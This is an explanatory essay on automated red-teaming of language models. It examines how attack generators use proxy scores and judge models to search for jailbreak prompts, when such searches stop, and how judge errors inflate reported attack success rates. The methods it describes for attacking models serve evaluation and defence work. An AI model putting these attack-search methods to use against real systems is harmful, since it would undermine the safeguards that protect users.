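# When Automated Red-Teaming Should Stop Optimizing Against a Proxy Score

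## What does an automated attack generator optimize?

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it misbehave. Testers write inputs meant to draw out harmful responses, such as help with a crime or text that breaks the developer's usage policy, and record which inputs work. Doing this by hand is slow and tedious, so testers often use an *attack generator*, a program that proposes such inputs and improves them using a score. The model under test is the *target*.

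*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming for generative models, treats the automated version as a search problem with three parts: a space of possible prompts, a goal, and an operation that moves the search from one prompt to the next. In *Red-Bandit* (2025) the same idea takes one line:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; r(T(p))$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $T(p)$ is the target's response to it, and $r$ is a score for how harmful that response is. The aim is to find the prompt with the highest $r$. The formula doesn't specify whether $r$ comes from a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a human, but having a person read every response is too slow for a search that needs thousands of scores. So the search usually maximizes a score from a rule or classifier.

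### One search, step by step

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a loop that starts with 50 prompts sampled from four public collections of harmful questions. The program sends each prompt to the target, a small open-weight model called Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and passes the response to OpenAI's moderation model. That model rates the response from 0 to 1 in each of several categories of unwanted content, and the rating for one category, "illicit", becomes the prompt's score. If the response looks like a refusal (it is short and matches one of 78 stock patterns), the program multiplies the score by 0.85. It then picks some prompts as parents, under rules that drop lineages whose scores have stopped improving. A language model rewrites or combines the parents, the new prompts go to the target, and the cycle repeats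 until it has processed 2,000 distinct prompts. A typical run takes 18 to 22 hours on one high-end GPU.

This is an evolutionary algorithm, a search method whose terms come from biology. The current candidates form a *population*, and each has a *fitness*, the number used to rank it. *Selection* picks parents from the population, usually the fitter ones. *Mutation* alters a parent, *crossover* mixes several, and one pass through these steps is a *generation*. The method needs no access to the target's internals, so it suits models that testers can reach only through an interface. It does need a fitness value for every candidate, and these values are its only information about which direction is better.

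Other attack generators use the same loop to change something other than the prompt. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the attacks. Each round takes 4 goals, generates 12 attacks for each, scores all 48, and adjusts the model's weights to favor attacks that scored above the average for their goal. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds to the attack-writing model's instructions instead of changing its weights. In all three systems, the score determines which version of the prompt, weights or instructions is kept.

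In the best configurations that Shelar and Desell tried, the top 50 prompts had a median score of 0.80, against 0.60 for a plain version of the search. The increase shows that the moderation model rated the responses as more illicit, but not that the responses contained anything usable. Shelar and Desell list independent safety judgments as future work.

### Two kinds of proxy score

The cheap number that a search maximizes is its *proxy score*. One kind compares texts. A text embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, write down a desired response in advance and score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

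$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{e(T(p)) \cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(T(p)) \rVert \, \lVert e(y) \rVert}$$

where $e$ is the embedding model and $y$ the desired response. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lapid and colleagues call this an "indirect fitness approximation", which is a fair description. A response can share the topic and phrasing of the desired one and still omit the part that would make it dangerous, and nothing in the formula looks for that part specifically. The attraction is price. Their runs made between 50,000 and 150,000 queries to the target, far more than anyone would read.

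The other kind of proxy score comes from a *judge*, a model that reads the target's response and scores how far the attack succeeded. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 with a rubric that covers whether the response fits the attacker's objective, how harmful its content is, and how detailed it is. It multiplies the parts into a score from 0 to 1, so a response that misses the objective earns next to nothing. According to the paper, a response must be on-topic and either harmful or detailed. Read literally, that gives some reward to a detailed, on-topic but harmless response, and the search optimizes for whatever the rubric rewards.

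A judge can also give a plain accept or reject, and often the same judge gives both a score and a verdict. In Liu and colleagues' system, the judge returns a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, the attack generator's reward is $1 - c$, and any attack with $c$ below 0.25 counts as a break. They use a graded score because their training method learns from differences within a group of attacks. If all 12 attacks on a goal get the same score, the group provides no training signal and they discard it. A graded score separates a flat refusal from a half-answer even when neither is a success. The reward can therefore rise from 0 to 0.75 without any attack counting as a break.

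("Proxy" has another meaning nearby. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, use it for cheap attacks whose success rates predict how a model will fare against expensive ones. No search climbs those.)

### What the tester wants to know

*Attack quality* is whether the target really did the harmful thing, and how seriously. A *gold label* is an expensive, trusted verdict on attack quality, usually from a human, that the search never uses. There is often a third measure between the proxy score and the gold label, the verdict of a held-out judge, which the tester also keeps out of the search. A *check* means getting a gold label or a held-out judge's verdict for a chosen attack.

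Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the same three things: an "attacker scorer" that picks the candidates, a judge $J$ that evaluates them, and an "oracle" criterion $s$ for what truly counts as undesirable behavior. They argue that an experiment should support conclusions about $s$, which testers generally cannot access directly, and that $J$ is often a highly imperfect version of $s$.

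Keeping a judge out of the search helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the judge used in the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues achieve a real separation by training against GPT-4.1's scores and counting successes afterwards with a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. The separation is weaker in a study by Huang and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine. In that study, a scorer selects the best of 392 responses and a judge evaluates it, but both were trained the same way on different samples of similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of the setup, the success rate was only modestly lower when the scorer selected the response than when the judge did. Such similar models should produce roughly this result whether or not either one tracks $s$.

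Attack quality also depends on whether the attack achieves its goal and how reliably it works. Liu and colleagues describe responses that break some rule without achieving the attack's goal, which a judge can still count as successes. Freenor and colleagues repeat each of 384 attacks 50 times against a target whose responses vary at random, and argue that the share of successes is at least part of an attack's quality. If each attack is tried only once, one that works one time in fifty can look the same as one that always works.

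The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, or ASR: the share of test behaviors, or of attempts, counted as successful attacks. The choice between behaviors and attempts matters a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the figure usually reflects the share of *goals* met, and a goal may count as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

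$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392, this is already 98%.

They also give the effect of judge error on a single-attempt ASR. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of real successes and a fraction $f$ of failures, the expected ASR is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. If the target never misbehaves ($\alpha = 0$) and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, the two formulas together again give an ASR of 98% after 392 attempts per goal, and every success is false. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent across attempts. They probably cluster, which would lower the figure for blind resampling, but a search builds new attempts from those that scored well, including those the judge wrongly accepted.

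### The surrogate analogy, and where it is weak

Researchers in evolutionary computation faced a version of this problem long before language models. *Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of fluid-dynamics simulations, which can take minutes to hours to evaluate one candidate design. Engineers therefore run a limited number of simulations, fit a faster model called a *surrogate* to the results, and use it to evaluate most candidates during the search. The surrogate's errors can lead the search to a *false optimum*, a point that scores well on the surrogate but not on the true fitness function.

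The proxy score corresponds to the surrogate, attack quality to the true fitness, and a gold label to a real evaluation. A held-out judge is a second approximation of attack quality, hopefully a better one than the proxy score.

It fits less well for repairing the surrogate. On-line methods keep running true evaluations during the search and refit the surrogate to them, while off-line methods use only the data they started with. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes false optima as the main weakness of off-line methods, because no new evaluation arrives to correct the surrogate. A judge in a red-teaming loop is close to the off-line case, because it is usually frozen and was never fitted to gold labels from that search. Liu and colleagues do retrain a small judge on verdicts from a larger one,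 Opus 4.8, and agreement between the two rises from 52.7% to 92.3%. But this brings the small judge closer to another approximation rather than fitting it to gold labels.

The red-teamer has one advantage over the off-line engineer. Jin and colleagues note that off-line solutions are hard to validate until someone implements them, but in red-teaming the target's response is already logged. The judge saves a person the time of reading that response, and a person can still spend that time to get a true evaluation at any point in the search.

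Evaluating an attack gives a less solid result than running a simulation, however. Engineers agree to treat a simulation's output as the truth. Attack quality has no exact evaluation, partly because the target's responses vary and partly because studies seldom define what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten "political activities" prompts in a published set of supposedly harmful requests. They found that complying would clearly violate the provider's policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven and was clearly fine for two. A careful human labeler could report accurately that the target complied with all ten and still tell the tester little about harm. Surrogate error is well defined in wing design, but in red-teaming any vagueness in the definition of success makes it vague too.

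### Three decisions that share a name

"Stopping" can mean ending the search on one behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, end an attack episode once the judge's score passes 0.9. It can mean ending a whole campaign, or the training of an attack generator, as Liu and colleagues do after 50 rounds. It can also mean no longer measuring a fixed system because the estimate is precise enough.

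Of the three stopping decisions, when to stop measuring a finished attack has the cleanest statistics. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps testing a model until the credible interval for its success rate, the range that probably contains the true value, is narrower than a chosen width. Across nine validation settings, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and reached equivalent overall conclusions. But the method requires exchangeable observations, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. An adaptive search violates this by design because it builds later candidates from earlier ones that scored well. Such precision rules therefore suit measuring a finished attack, but they should not be used unchanged in the search loop. The decisions at issue here are the other two: when to give up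 on or accept a behavior, and when to end a campaign or a training run.

Stopping late wastes queries. Trying 727 candidate prompts for each behavior took Beyer and colleagues about 29 minutes on a high-end GPU, or roughly 144 GPU-hours for one model across their 300 behaviors. Stopping late also collects false successes, for the reason shown in the 98% example. Stopping early understates what a patient attacker could do. Pilditch worries about this even for plain measurement, and the tool requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that rare successes have a chance to appear.

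Both errors can occur in the same search. If a tester stops searching on a behavior as soon as the proxy score passes a threshold, and the score is wrong, the tester records a false success and misses the chance to find a real attack, if there is one. This matters less when the goal is to find one example of a flaw to fix, because the tester can stop at the first confirmed attack. It matters more when the tester reports an ASR, because both errors affect the reported rate.

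It is also impossible to tell from the success rate alone which error is at work. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, a published baseline reported a success rate of 0.31 for 160 unmodified harmful prompts with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues resampled the same prompts 50 times at a high-randomness setting, with a different judge, and got 0.83. A tester who stopped after one try would have reported a much safer model. But fifty tries also give a judge fifty chances to be wrong, so the increase could come from real successes that one try missed or from the judge's mistakes.

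## How do attack generators decide to stop now?

Published attack generators use four kinds of stopping rule, and many combine several. A generator may stop when it uses up a fixed search budget, when the judge first accepts an attack, or when the score passes a threshold. It may also drop individual candidates that look weak. All four rules depend on either the amount of search or the search's own success signal, so none can detect that the score has stopped tracking attack quality.

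### Two rules from 2023

The genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues, which scores responses by embedding similarity, has a fixed budget. It always runs for 100 generations, whatever happens during the run. In each generation, it tries every candidate in a population of 10, 20 or 30 on 50 randomly chosen harmful requests, which adds up to the 50,000 to 150,000 queries mentioned earlier.

Afterwards they tried the best candidate on the 30% of requests that they had kept out of the search. They counted a response as a success if it began with a set affirmative phrase and contained none of five stock refusals. The average success rate was between 94% and 99%, depending on the embedding model and the target. Success on the held-out requests is good evidence that an attack carries over to new requests, but little evidence that the responses are harmful. One of the paper's examples of a successful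 attack answers a request about poisoning a water supply by describing a spray against garden pests. A strict string match would reject this response, but only because it begins "Sure, here is the" instead of the required "Sure, here is a".

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) stops its search after a maximum number of iterations, or earlier if the opening words of the target's response contain no refusal keyword. This keyword check is a different proxy from the one the search optimizes, which is the probability that the target begins its response with an affirmative phrase. Computing that probability requires access to the target's internals.

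The keyword test was wrong in both directions. Some responses contained no refusal but were off topic, and others answered the question but added a warning that looked like a refusal. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore had a GPT model recheck the responses. On Vicuna 7B, an early open-weight chatbot, the success rate fell from 97.7% to 91.7%. On Llama 2 7B Chat it rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. If a search stops when a response passes the keyword test, an off-topic response can end it before it finds a successful attack, and a warning mistaken for a refusal can keep it running after it has found one.

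The recheck also reversed the ranking of AutoDAN's two search algorithms on Vicuna. The more elaborate algorithm scored higher than the simpler one by keywords, 97.7% to 97.3%, but lower on the recheck, 91.7% to 95.0%.

### Fixed budgets

Some attack generators still use a fixed budget. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows 120 attempts per behavior, in 15 rounds of 8. After each round, the program adjusts the generator's weights toward the attacks that scored best, and it resets the weights before the next behavior. It doesn't stop at the first success. In one reported case, the number of successful candidates in each of the first eight rounds was 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4, and the final reported attack came from the eighth round.

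The budget's main benefit is a fair comparison. A version with frozen weights gets the same 120 attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the rise in average ASR from 55.9% to 72.4% when the weights are updated. The budget also limits cost without relying on the judge.

It gives no protection against the judge's mistakes, because the search still has 120 chances to find one. Red-TTT's reported ASR comes from the HarmBench classifier plus a check for refusal phrases, and the same classifier provides the most heavily weighted part of the reward. Hu and colleagues recognized this problem and re-scored the responses from one of their three starting generators with Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the reward. On gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the ASR fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, and the frozen version's ASR fell from 27.5% to 3.5%. The drop was much smaller on DeepSeek-V4-Pro,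 from 44.0% to 35.5%.

The version with updated weights stayed ahead on all four targets, so the budget supported a comparison between methods. But the paper overstates this result when it adds that stricter judging lowers the rates but not the effect. The lead on gpt-oss-20b fell from 20 percentage points to 4, and it shrank on the other three targets too. Estimates of how easily gpt-oss-20b breaks would also differ greatly depending on which of the two judges was used.

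### Score thresholds

When the judge gives a graded score, the search can end once the score is high enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the search on a goal ends when a response is rated 10 or after ten iterations.

A threshold mainly protects against accepting partial answers. It also gives the tester some control over false successes, since a higher threshold should let fewer of them through. However, some real successes score below the threshold, and the search then continues unnecessarily.

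MAD-MAX reached its threshold on 96% of 50 goals with GPT-4o as the target, after an average of 12.9 queries, and on 98% with Gemini Pro, after 8.8. Such short searches give the evaluator few chances to be wrong. However, GPT-4o was the evaluator, wrote the attacks, and was also the target in one of the two experiments, so a blind spot in GPT-4o could affect all three roles.

Schoepf and colleagues suggest continuing the search past the first success until it has found a chosen number of jailbreaks per goal, to produce training examples for a safer model. The same change would help a tester who doubts the judge, because a reviewer who rejects one of the responses the judge accepted may still find a real success among the others.

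### Giving up on weak candidates

Most candidates fail, so the program can save queries by dropping them early. MAD-MAX discards off-topic prompts and near-duplicates (prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95) before they reach the target. After each iteration, it keeps only the ten best-rated attempts.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) justify their stopping rule statistically in *Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?*. Their attacks try to make GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, name the person in a photograph, which OpenAI had trained it not to do. The program tests each candidate prompt on up to 16 photographs and keeps the prompt if it gets the right name at least 70% of the time. It drops the prompt if all of the first five attempts fail.

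They present this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the prompt's true success rate is at least 70%. If it is exactly 70%, five failures in a row have probability

$$(1 - 0.7)^5 = 0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

which is below their chosen error limit of 0.005. Four failures would not be enough, because $0.3^4$ is about 0.0081.

With these settings, the early stop drops only prompts that the full test would have rejected. A prompt that has failed five times can succeed on at most 11 of 16 photographs, or 68.75%, which is below the required 70%. Each early stop saves 11 queries. The program could save more by stopping after any five failures, even if they aren't the first five results.

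The rule does not screen out prompts that pass by luck. A prompt has to succeed on at least 12 of the 16 photographs, and one with a true success rate of 50% does so about 3.8% of the time. Each round produces 100 prompts, so if all of them had that success rate, about four would still enter the pool the program uses to build later prompts. A second test on new photographs would remove most of these.

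Wu and colleagues knew who was in each photograph, so they could check a name exactly. Most red-teaming relies on a judge to decide what counts as a failure, and a program that drops candidates based on the judge's verdicts can lose real attacks that the judge doesn't recognize. A 70% requirement also suits a tester who wants reliable attacks, but it is far too strict for someone looking for rare failures, because a prompt that works one time in ten fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

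### Halting at the first acceptance

The remaining rule is to stop as soon as the judge labels an attack successful. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe a system built around this rule and are unusually open about how it affects their results.

REPRO starts with 24 candidate prompts for a behavior and sends them all to the target. A judge built on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B labels each response as compliant or refusing. If any response is labeled compliant, the search on that behavior stops. Otherwise REPRO keeps the best three candidates, creates 21 new ones and tests those. A search that needs $k$ further rounds uses $24 + 21k$ queries.

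The program also uses a crude convergence test to decide when to give up. If the success rate improves too little over a window of 10 to 20 iterations, the program restarts with more disruptive settings. If progress stalls again after three restarts, it abandons the search. In practice, almost every search ended with an acceptance.

REPRO reports an ASR of 100% with this procedure on 36 targets, from Llama 2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 (none is a current flagship). Query logs remain for 211 behaviors and cover only a few of those targets. In these logs, the median search took 24 queries, the size of the default initial population, so more than half of the behaviors needed no evolution. The longest search took 5,589 queries.

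Stopping at the first acceptance avoids waste, and it suits a tester who wants one example of a flaw and will read it. It causes problems when the acceptances are also the result. REPRO's judge guides the search, ends it and produces the reported ASR. If the judge wrongly accepts a response, the program records the behavior as solved and does not return to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that judge error "accumulates into the reported ASR" and that a claim of 100% leaves no room for false positives.

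They contrast this with fixed-budget methods, where they expect errors to average out. Errors do average out if the method reports the share of all *attempts* that succeed. But a method such as Red-TTT gives each behavior many attempts and counts it as solved if any one succeeds, so errors accumulate there too, though only until the budget runs out.

For a given cap on the number of tries, stopping at the judge's first acceptance doesn't change the count of solved behaviors, since one acceptance is enough for a behavior to count. But it does leave less evidence, because if that acceptance was false, a later try might have found a real success.

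### The arithmetic of first acceptance

The earlier formula for at least one success in many attempts also covers false successes, with the judge's error rate in place of the attack's success rate. Suppose that no candidate for some behavior truly succeeds, and that the judge wrongly accepts each one with probability $f$. If the errors are independent, it rejects all $N$ candidates with probability $(1-f)^N$, so the chance that the search reports a success within $N$ tries is

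$$P(\text{false success}) = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

With $f$ at 0.1%, which means a judge that is right about 999 failed attacks in every 1,000, the formula gives:

| Candidates tried | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|
| 24 (REPRO's median) | 2.4% |
| 120 (Red-TTT's budget) | 11.3% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 5,589 (REPRO's longest search) | 99.6% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not measure REPRO's false-accept rate, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

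Most behaviors are not impossible, so it helps to add real successes. Let a fraction $s$ of candidates truly succeed, and suppose the judge accepts all of those. The first acceptance is then false with probability

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{s + (1-s)f}$$

At the same $f$, fewer than 1% of first acceptances are false if one candidate in ten works, half are false if one in 1,000 works, and 91% are false if one in 10,000 works. The same judge, with the same error rate per candidate, can therefore be almost perfectly reliable on easy behaviors and nearly useless on hard ones. Whether a method reports 90% or 100% success depends on the hard behaviors.

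REPRO's 211 logged searches averaged 161 queries each, or about 34,000 in total. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% per query, the expected number of false acceptances is at most about 34, enough to affect 16% of the behaviors if each fell on a different one. Nearly all of these errors would fall in the longer half of the searches, because the shorter half used no more than 8% of the queries.

### When the judge's errors are correlated

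A judge's mistakes probably cluster. If all 24 prompts in a population were near-copies that drew the same response, the judge would in effect give one verdict, and the chance of a false success would be close to 0.1% instead of the 2.4% expected if mistakes were independent.

Errors can also cluster by behavior. Suppose the judge never errs on 90% of behaviors and wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks on the other 10%. The average error rate is still 0.1%. After 24 tries, the expected share of falsely solved behaviors is 2.1%, almost the same as before. After 5,589 tries it is 10%, compared with 99.6% if errors were spread evenly, because the search can only exploit the judge on behaviors where it errs. For a fixed average error rate, variation between behaviors always lowers the expected share.

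Selection has the opposite effect, because $f$ may rise as a search builds on candidates the judge overrated. If $f$ stayed at 0.1% for the first 24 candidates and then rose to 1% for the next ten rounds of 21, the chance of a false success would be 88%, compared with 21% at a constant 0.1%.

In REPRO, judge errors can also spread from one behavior to another. The program saves accepted attacks and uses them for up to 8 of the 24 starting candidates on later behaviors, and it favors strategies that have worked before. A wrongly accepted attack can therefore be reused and can also count as a success for its strategy. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that this reuse makes results on different behaviors and targets no longer independent, but they discuss it as a head start for later searches, not as a way for judge errors to spread.

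So the formula doesn't predict any particular system's error well. It better supports the weaker claim that a judge's accuracy on single responses is a poor guide to the accuracy of a search that continues until the judge agrees.

### How good is REPRO's judge?

Alotaibi and Ahmed offer two kinds of counter-evidence. They re-scored the accepted attacks on two benchmarks using those benchmarks' own grading instructions, and again got 100%. They note that they used the benchmarks' instructions but not their judge models. The result shows that the verdicts stay the same when the grading instructions are worded differently, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent judge.

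In the more informative check, GPT-4 and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B graded 365 saved responses from five targets alongside Qwen3-8B, using the same rubric. All three agreed on 80% of the responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much worse on one of the newer targets, Grok 4.1 Fast, where all three agreed on only 61% of 33 responses.

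According to the paper, Qwen3-8B was usually the stricter judge when the three disagreed. It says that GPT-4 was more permissive than Qwen3-8B in 54 of their 60 disagreements, so switching to GPT-4 would raise REPRO's success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this asymmetry their strongest evidence that Qwen3-8B is not a lenient judge.

The paper's table of disagreements shows the reverse. It lists 54 responses that Qwen3-8B accepted and GPT-4 rejected, and 6 the other way round. Summing the table's rows gives 237 acceptances out of 365 responses for Qwen3-8B, 223 for Mistral and 189 for GPT-4. These totals match across all three pairwise comparisons. If the columns had been swapped by mistake, the totals would differ, with Qwen3-8B accepting 189 responses in one comparison and 223 in another. More likely, the table is right and the text describes it incorrectly.

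In that case the in-loop judge was the most lenient of the three, and GPT-4 rejected 23% of the responses that judge had accepted. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, so 23% of REPRO's successes aren't necessarily false, and human readers would have to decide which model was right about those 54 responses. The sample doesn't give a value for $f$ either, because the researchers deliberately drew about 70% of it from responses already marked as successes, while a hard search consists mostly of failures. But the check no longer supports the claim that a different judge would have raised the ASR.

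Alotaibi and Ahmed describe an experiment that would settle the matter, in which human annotators and a trusted judge not used in the search would grade a sample of the solved behaviors. The share of false successes would then be reported next to the ASR. Given the arithmetic above, the sample should be weighted heavily toward the longest searches, because a random sample would consist mostly of behaviors solved within the first 24 queries, where even a mediocre judge has had few chances to err.

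## Do rising proxy scores mean better attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed propose having people grade the attacks that a judge accepted. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a much larger scale with other attack generators. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a judge had scored as harmful, and the labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%).

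This share is the *judge precision*, the fraction of accepted attacks that gold labels confirm. When it is low, a reported ASR is probably too high. But a search could produce mostly false successes and still find more real ones every round, so low precision alone doesn't show that a rising score is meaningless. Evidence on whether attacks improve as the score rises is more limited and mixed.

### Human labels for 6,642 accepted responses

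Schwinn and colleagues randomly sampled 100 behaviors from the HarmBench test set and ran five attacks against four open-weight targets with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks differ in whether and how they use a judge. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses judge scores in its optimization, while plain GCG maximizes the probability of an affirmative reply. Direct prompting just repeats the request. The paper lists the fifth attack, PAIR, among those that don't use judge feedback, but its description of PAIR includes such feedback.

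A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every response from 0 to 1, and only responses above 0.5 went to human labelers. They rated each one from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves, and workers hired through a labeling company labeled the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with the workers 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

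Some of the paper's printed figures are wrong. One passage gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches add up to 6,642. Another gives 78% for the 1,437 harmful responses and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones, and calls the split relatively balanced. The paper must have swapped these percentages, because the two counts add up to 6,642 and it also reports that ratings become rarer from 1 to 5. The 22% is pooled across attacks and targets, so precision for a single attack or target could be well above or below it.

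Schwinn and colleagues then tested whether four other judges could do better. They built a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack-target pair, so that guessing would score 50%. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The judges' average accuracy is given as 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption, both close to guessing.

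Changing the judges' thresholds didn't help much. For the judge JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. That area is the probability that the judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

### How far the near-chance result reaches

This test is harder for judges than it first appears, because every response in it had already passed StrongREJECT. A second judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would accept everything in the balanced subset and score exactly 50%, since only half of those responses are harmful. Its accuracy on unfiltered responses could still be excellent. If 100 of 10,000 responses were harmful, and both judges accepted 90 of these plus 198 harmless ones, each judge would be right about 97.9% of all responses.

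The result means that four judges could barely separate StrongREJECT's real successes from its mistakes. It doesn't mean that judges label attacks at random in general, but it is still a problem for a tester who hopes to use one judge to check what another has accepted.

Studies that include rejected responses report much better figures. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on 400 responses that included refusals and another 330 that didn't. The HarmBench classifier, which did so badly on the balanced subset, agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It reached 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second. (It may have had a small advantage, since the first set came from the work that introduced JADES.)

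These accuracies are compatible with a precision of 22%. JADES's figures on the second set imply that it accepted about 67 of the 73 real successes and 10 of the 257 failures, for a precision of 87%. With the same error rates in a search where one response in 100 was a real success, the judge would classify about 96% of responses correctly, but only 19% of the attacks it accepted would be real successes. Real successes may well have been that rare in attacks that made thousands of attempts per request.

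Labeling only accepted responses also hides the real successes that a judge missed, which can outnumber the false ones. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples. It wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, or roughly 8 false successes and 58 missed ones. Most of the examples came from a sample balanced between accepted and rejected responses, so these counts don't apply directly to a search in which most attempts fail.

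*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three general-purpose language models as judges on 596 human-labeled responses. Their precision was between 0.81 and 0.94, but they found only 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks. A search guided by the worst judge would discard most of its successful attacks and report an attack success rate that was too low.

Judges seem to do better when they have something concrete to check. *SynChain* (2026) attacks AI agents that operate computers, and its judge reads a record of the agent's actions. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 randomly sampled runs, and in all four errors it counted a failed attack as a success. The paper reports a test that found no systematic bias (p = 0.125), but that is the lowest p-value the test could have produced with only four disagreements.

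### Harm over the course of a search

Schwinn and colleagues also tracked human ratings from early to late in the optimization of several attacks. The harmfulness ratings stayed roughly flat, and responses didn't become easier to judge. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimizing for noise specific to the judge.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Judge scores didn't rise consistently in the same experiment, so it doesn't clearly show scores rising while quality stays flat. The labels also cover only accepted responses. Suppose a search begins with 10 accepted responses per 1,000 attempts and ends with 100, and 30% of them are real successes at both points. Average harm among accepted responses could stay flat while real successes rise from 3 to 30 per 1,000 attempts.

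The paper's appendix offers an explanation that fits this possibility. Attacks may mainly break down the target's refusals without making its compliant answers more harmful. That would count as progress for a tester measuring how often the target complies, but not for one measuring how severe its answers are.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a rising score without better attacks in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They train attack generators on StrongREJECT's score, in repeated cycles, and count a response as a success only if it scores above 0.8. One generator attacked a model defended by Circuit Breakers, a training method that makes a model produce incoherent text in reply to harmful requests. The generator's mean score on the training behaviors rose from 0.073 to 0.313, but its success rate fell.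 The researchers suspect that it had learned to make milder requests, which more often drew a somewhat harmful response.

The average rose because many responses became slightly harmful, but the tester was looking for seriously harmful ones. A poor choice of summary score can therefore misdirect a search even if the judge scores every response correctly.

### Correcting the success rate

A tester who knows the judge's precision can adjust the reported ASR, most simply by multiplying the two. When Schwinn and colleagues did this in one comparison, Best-of-N went from the highest ASR of any attack to the lowest.

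Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, had already found through human grading in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that their judge's false-positive rate depended on the target. The judge counted it as a success when some targets asked clarifying questions without giving any harmful content, or described an input image instead of answering.

Multiplying by precision treats each solved behavior as if it rested on one accepted response. If a behavior has $K$ accepted responses, each real with probability $p$, the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^K$ gives the chance that at least one is real, provided they are independent. This is why Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted responses per behavior instead of stopping at the first. Limbach and colleagues apply this to every behavior and take the average. With $B$ behaviors, that comes to

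$$\text{corrected ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(1-\hat p)^{K_b}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the precision estimated from human labels, and behavior $b$ has $K_b$ accepted responses.

The corrected ASR can depend heavily on the choice of correction. With a reported ASR of 90% and a precision of 20%, multiplying the two gives 18%, while the formula above gives 80% if every solved behavior has ten accepted responses. An attack that makes thousands of attempts can collect many accepted responses per behavior, so Best-of-N's fall from first to last may depend partly on which correction the researchers applied.

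The higher figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because judge errors cluster by behavior. Suppose all ten accepted responses are real for one in five solved behaviors, and all ten are false for the rest. Precision is still 20%, and the true rate among the accepted attacks is 18%. When every solved behavior has the same number of accepted responses, simple multiplication gives the lowest rate consistent with the labels.

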